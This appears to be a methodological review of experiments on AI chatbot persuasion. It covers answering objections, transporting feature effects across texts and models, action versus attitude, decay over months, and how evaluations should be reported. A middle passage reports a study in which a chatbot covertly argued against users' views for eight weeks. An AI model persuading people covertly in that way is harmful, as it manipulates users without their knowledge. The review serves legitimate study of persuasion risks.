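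Such an experiment should include more than one question, because sounding certain may reduce an AI's influence on later questions. Claude's lead over the humans began at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point per question, mostly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, while compliance with human partners hardly changed after the same experience. People who catch a mistake may also know more, so catching it may not explain the whole drop.

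### What else changes when a chatbot answers an objection

Suppose a reader objects that without the parking rule, residents will fill the streets with their cars. A chatbot that replies answers her objection, but it also interacts with her, uses something it knows about her and gives her more information. Most experiments change several of these features together.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of persuasion research found that two-sided messages, which mention arguments against their own position, persuade more than one-sided messages if they refute those arguments. Outside advertising, two-sided messages that don't refute the opposing arguments persuade less than one-sided ones. When a chatbot concedes an objection without refuting it, the concession is close to a hedge because it limits the claim.

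Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 2.94 pp with GPT-4o and 3.60 pp with GPT-4.5. In conversation the model could answer objections, but it could also say much more. If each extra claim added 0.30 pp, as the slope across prompts in that study suggests, ten or twelve more claims would account for the whole difference.

Altay and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, came closer to holding the information fixed. They wrote rebuttals to common arguments against genetically modified food. Some people used a chatbot to pick which concerns they wanted answered, and others saw the full list of arguments and rebuttals. Both versions improved attitudes more than a statement about the scientific consensus did, and the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot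 did better than the list. This suggests that letting people choose from a menu adds little to the effect of the rebuttals themselves. Rebuttals may still need to address the reader's own objection, because people given the list could find theirs in it.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of interaction and customization separately. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on schools. It used one generic message, one message customized to the person, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds. Most of these moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for customization or interaction. The interview, which offered no new arguments, tended to do worst and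 had no clear effect on immigration attitudes.

This may not conflict with the larger study, where the gains from conversation were 41% and 52% of the static message's effect. For an effect of 2.5 to 4 pp, proportional gains would be 1 to 2 pp, and Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 pp. Their customized messages also drew on demographic and political characteristics. Knowing that someone is a 50-year-old Republican doesn't reveal which argument is holding her back.

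### Knowing the reason in advance

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three forms of personalization that used people's reasons for their views. In one, the prompt included the user's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers used such explanations, along with nine details such as age and party, to train the model or the reward model used to pick its replies. Across all three, personalization added 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single version added more than 1 pp.

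Users in the comparison group could also type their objections, and the model could then answer them. The 0.43 pp difference is therefore roughly the effect of knowing users' reasons a few turns earlier, not the full effect of answering their objections. A chatbot that never answered objections might do much worse than either group.

Research on false beliefs has the opposite gap, because the AI nearly always answers the person's own reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo present tailored counterevidence to 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories, whose belief fell by about 20%. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI that fact-checked the specific claim each person had described reduced confidence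 in it more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. Tailoring the reply to the person's values instead of to information made no significant difference, but both versions answered the person's own claim, so comparing them doesn't show how much answering it contributed.

### People argue back less with an AI

A chatbot can answer only the objections that people raise or that it anticipates. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, published with S. Jung, in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that their partner was an AI and others that it was human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI's position was fixed, so there seemed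 little point in trying to change it.

The label was the only difference between the groups, so it caused both results. This doesn't establish mediation, meaning that people were persuaded more because they argued less. People who are already starting to agree also have less to argue about, and the label may have made the partner seem better informed. Researchers could test Tomaino's explanation by asking a random half of each group to write down their objections before reading each reply. If arguing back protects people from persuasion, this should shrink the difference in persuasion between the two labels.

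Attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if long, fast messages also leave people too little time to object, the AI's effects might fade sooner than those of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both effects again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, so the AI's didn't fade faster. But the interval for the human persuaders' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 pp, or from nothing to about a quarter of the original effect, so the follow-up is too imprecise to show much about how carefully people had thought.

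### Isolating the answer to an objection

To isolate the effect of answering objections, an experiment would need to vary only whether the reply answers the user's own objection, and keep the amount of information, the interaction and the AI's knowledge of the user the same. None of the experiments above does this.

One way to measure the effect of answering objections is to swap rebuttals between participants. Before the conversation, each participant writes down their main reason for disagreeing. A model then writes a rebuttal to each reason, keeping the length and number of claims the same. Half of the participants get the rebuttal to their own reason, and the other half get one written for someone with a different reason. For example, a participant who worries about crowded streets might read why developers won't keep the savings for themselves. The evaluator arranges the swap so that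 each rebuttal appears equally often in both halves, which is possible as long as no single reason accounts for more than half of the participants. Both halves then read the same set of texts, so a difference in agreement can't come from one half reading stronger arguments, more claims or a more confident tone.

A reply that ignores what the reader said may also seem rude, so a second coin flip could decide whether the reply first acknowledges the reader's reason ("You're worried about crowded streets"). Among readers who get somebody else's rebuttal, this also tests the effect of mentioning an objection without answering it. Asking for reasons in advance gets objections even from people who wouldn't bother to argue with an AI.

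Detecting an effect of 2 percentage points would take about 1,600 people per group, as in the proposed experiment on claims. Detecting an effect as small as that of personalization, 0.43 points, would take about 34,000 per group.

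## Do feature effects hold for other texts, models and settings?

Suppose an evaluator finds that six-claim answers about parking persuade paid volunteers 2 percentage points more than one-claim answers. A developer who wants to use this result may be working with different texts, such as medical answers, or a different model, and may care about a different outcome, such as whether people sign a petition. Ordinary users also aren't paid to discuss the topic, as the volunteers were. An effect can hold across some of these differences but not others, so researchers need separate evidence for each.

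### Other texts

Lin and colleagues developed Text-Transport, the method in their 2023 paper, to estimate a natural effect in texts that nobody has tested. It starts from a *source* collection whose texts researchers randomly assigned to readers. The *target* collection needs no reader responses at all. Each source text $x$ gets the weight

$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}$

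so texts that are typical of the target count for more. The weighted average of the source responses then estimates the average response to the target texts. The analyst does this for texts with the feature and for texts without it, and subtracts.

In the earlier example of factual and long answers, the natural effect of facts was 3.8 pp. Now suppose a new phone assistant writes mostly short answers:

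| | Score | Share in source | Share in target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, short | 52 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |
| Factual, long | 55 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Other, short | 50 | 80% | 90% | 1.125 |
| Other, long | 53 | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |

(The shares are calculated separately for the factual answers and for the others.) The weighted averages are 52.9 and 50.3, so the natural effect for the new assistant is 2.6 pp. The isolated effect is still 2 pp, because facts add the same amount to short and long answers here. If they didn't, the analyst would need to use the target texts as $P^*$.

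The estimate for factual answers now depends heavily on the short ones, which were rare in the source. With these weights, 1,000 factual answers give about as much precision as 390 drawn from the target mix. If the source had contained no short factual answers, there would have been none to reweight. This is why the method requires overlap, meaning that any text that could occur in the target could also occur in the source. Lin and colleagues give technical manuals and Shakespearean poetry as an example of collections that are probably too different to meet this condition.

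Real texts differ in more than length, so researchers have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to predict which collection a text came from. If the collections are equally large and the classifier gives a text an 80% chance of coming from the target, the text's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Alternatively, they can prompt a language model with a description of each collection and divide the text's probability under the target description by its probability under the other. These probabilities are tiny, which makes their ratio unstable.

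Lin and colleagues tested both versions on collections where they knew the responses to the target texts. On comments from the social media sites Reddit and Gab, the classifier version had an error of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for a model that only predicted the responses and 0.94 for the language-model version. On a collection of emotional sentences, the language-model version had the lowest error, at 0.38, compared with 0.83 for the classifier version and 0.90 for the prediction-only model. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that either version works without testing it on texts with known responses.

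The Reddit and Gab comments also show that effects can change with the texts. Internet slang, expressions of insight and mentions of family had no significant effect on whether Reddit comments seemed hateful. When the estimates were transported to Gab, all three features made comments seem less hateful, and estimates made directly from Gab comments agreed. Crowdworkers rated the comments from both sites, and the method adjusted only for the different mix of texts, so it can't show how Gab's own users would react.

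Researchers can reweight readers in a similar way. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* to compare chatbots with a campaign advertisement against raising the minimum wage. They reweighted participants from an earlier experiment on the advertisement to resemble their own participants on ten recorded traits. The advertisement's estimated effect fell from 9.7 pp to 5.9 pp, although the two samples had similar averages on those traits. Unrecorded traits could also matter.

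### Other models

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the information prompt from the 2025 persuasion study works with other models. In the first of their two experiments, with 12,988 people, chatbots argued about the minimum wage or about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people taking its side:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
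|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |

The standard errors of the differences are about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could explain the three gains but is unlikely to explain the loss for GPT-4.1. The same instruction can apparently help with one model and do harm with another.

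This doesn't mean that *facts* persuade less when GPT-4.1 writes them. If readers don't know which model they are talking to, the model can affect them only through its text. So either the prompt changed the number of claims by a different amount with GPT-4.1, or GPT-4.1 also changed something else, such as its tone. Counting the claims in each group would help show which happened. The effect of a text feature is more likely to carry over to a new model than the effect of a prompt, which researchers have to retest whenever the model changes.

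### From agreement to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

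The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a relationship. With only eight points, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8, and noise in the estimated effects pulls the correlation towards zero.

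The results for the information prompt are more convincing. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by about 12 pp, compared with 13 pp for the others. In the second, it changed attitudes the most of the eight strategies but raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 pp. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 pp, and a prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 pp.

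An exploratory analysis suggests why. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. New facts may change opponents' attitudes without getting them to sign, and supporters may need encouragement to act more than another reason to agree.

Costello and colleagues also found that effects on beliefs did not always carry over to behaviour. An AI's arguments for and against conspiracy theories both changed participants' beliefs, but only the arguments against the theories had much effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote.

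The donation experiment in the 2026 comparison of AI with expert persuaders suggests that facts can get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted an AI to give concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves, then let people give the charity any part of a £1 bonus after the conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pp (about 21 pence), and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pp.

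But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those facts. Every AI fundraising conversation used the same model and prompt, and the AI differed from the canvassers in many other ways, including how much it could write and how fast. To test the effect of the facts, researchers would need a second AI group that got messages of the same length, with the same number of facts, but about child poverty in general.

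### Months later

Most of these experiments measured the outcome right after the conversation. In the comparison with experts, the AI's 12.9 pp effect on attitudes had shrunk to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3) when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months later. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In the donation experiment, people got a new £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

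If a feature's advantage of 2 pp shrank in the same proportion, about 0.3 pp would be left. Detecting that would take about 70,000 people per group instead of 1,600. The effects of different features may also fade at different rates. For example, the effect of a memorable story might last longer than that of nine statistics, but the follow-up can't show this because it compared AI with human persuaders.

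Users also encounter a product's features repeatedly, and the effects can change over time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) collects lessons from companies' long-running experiments, including one at the music service Pandora, where the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and a year. By contrast, in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a friendlier chatbot was more engaging, but this effect shrank over the month. A single conversation can't show whether a feature's effect will grow or shrink with repeated use.

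### People who didn't sign up to be persuaded

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in something closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, 3,160 participants had access to a chatbot. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

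The experiment varied the setting and the openness of the persuasion. It didn't vary one feature of the answers while holding the rest fixed, so it can't show that facts or hedges stop working outside the laboratory. Openness itself probably didn't make the difference. Costello and colleagues found that telling participants an AI would try to persuade them did not clearly change its effect on conspiracy beliefs (the effect was 1.8 points weaker, with an interval from 6.1 weaker to 2.5 stronger). A simpler explanation is that the open conversation made everyone discuss the policy. If the topic had come up for only one in ten stealth users and had shifted them as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been 0.036, close to what Kalla found. Many small nudges with little effect on anybody would give the same average.

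Outside experiments, most people don't start the conversation. Tadepalli (2026) cites a 2026 US midterm campaign where 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Simon (2026) likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the hard part, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

Low engagement makes every effect smaller, but it can also change which feature is best. Here are two invented ways for a campaign chatbot to open a conversation:

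| Opening | Voters who reply | Effect on those who reply | Effect per voter contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the policy | 1.7% | 12 pp | 0.20 pp |
| A friendly question | 3.0% | 9 pp | 0.27 pp |

A laboratory study that pays everyone to take part would rank the facts as most persuasive, even though a campaign that used them would persuade fewer people. Researchers can avoid this mistake by randomizing the opening before people decide whether to reply and including everyone they contacted in the analysis.

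The conversation may also affect people who reply differently from those who don't. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that the benefit of an AI's emotional support depended on whether people had chosen it. Sharing emotions with an AI also made them more likely to choose an AI over a human next time, so the group that chooses AI changes as people use the product. One remedy is to ask all participants whether they want the conversation, assign it at random regardless of their answer, and report the effect separately for those who said yes.

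### Features that stop impressing people

An experiment changes one chatbot's answers while all the others stay the same. If every chatbot began to give nine figures per answer, nine figures would no longer suggest unusual care, and users might discount them. How much this matters depends on why the feature works. Facts that give readers new reasons can still do so when facts are common, but an effect that comes only from the number of facts is likely to fade.

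People can learn some resistance to persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning, shown to randomly chosen participants before an AI tried to change their views, helped protect them. But a warning about AI is different from months of experience with one feature. A trial could test the effect of such experience by giving some people fact-heavy answers on unrelated topics for several weeks and others plain answers, then randomizing whether each person gets a fact-heavy or plain answer about parking.

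### Can the ranking survive when the effects shrink?

A developer choosing between two versions of an answer only needs to know which has the larger effect. If both effects are ten times smaller in everyday use, the choice stays the same. Companies seem to reason this way. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that they mostly check whether short-run and long-run results agree in sign or significance, which can be easier to achieve than agreement in size.

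Some orderings have held up well. In the comparison with experts, AI beat human persuaders on all ten policy issues and in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, and it was still 1.5 pp ahead at the follow-up. Removing the facts from a conversation also weakened persuasion about conspiracy theories, a topic far from the policy questions of the 2025 study. (The AI's lead over people is an ordering of persuaders, though, and a feature worth 1 or 2 pp has much less room for error.)

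In the petition experiments, however, the information prompt ranked first for one outcome and last for another, and Chen and colleagues found that its advantage could reverse with a different model. Both reversals came from comparing prompts, so other changes in the text could explain them, but they are still a good reason not to treat one ranking as general. A laboratory ranking seems fairly safe to apply when the outcome and the kind of text stay the same and users only see less of the text. It is much less safe to apply when the developer cares about action instead of agreement, or when the feature affects who keeps reading.

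### What an evaluation report should state

Readers can judge whether a feature effect holds elsewhere only if they know what the researchers tested. An evaluation report should give the texts' topics, number and length, and the range of the feature, since a result from texts with 4 to 12 claims is weak evidence about texts with 37. Publishing the texts lets others calculate transport weights. The report should also give the exact model version, the date and the full prompt, and describe how the prompt changed the answers.

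The description of the users should cover how researchers recruited and paid them, what the users already believed, whether they knew the chatbot's aim and whether they could leave. It should also say how many of those invited took part. For outcomes, readers need the wording of the question, the scale and the time between the conversation and the measurement. If the report makes a claim about behaviour, it should name the action researchers observed.

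The main result of the parking experiment might then read: "Replacing one claim with six in 150-word answers about parking rules raised agreement by 2 percentage points among 3,200 paid British adults, who gave their opinions immediately after the conversation. The experiment did not measure signing, voting or later opinions."
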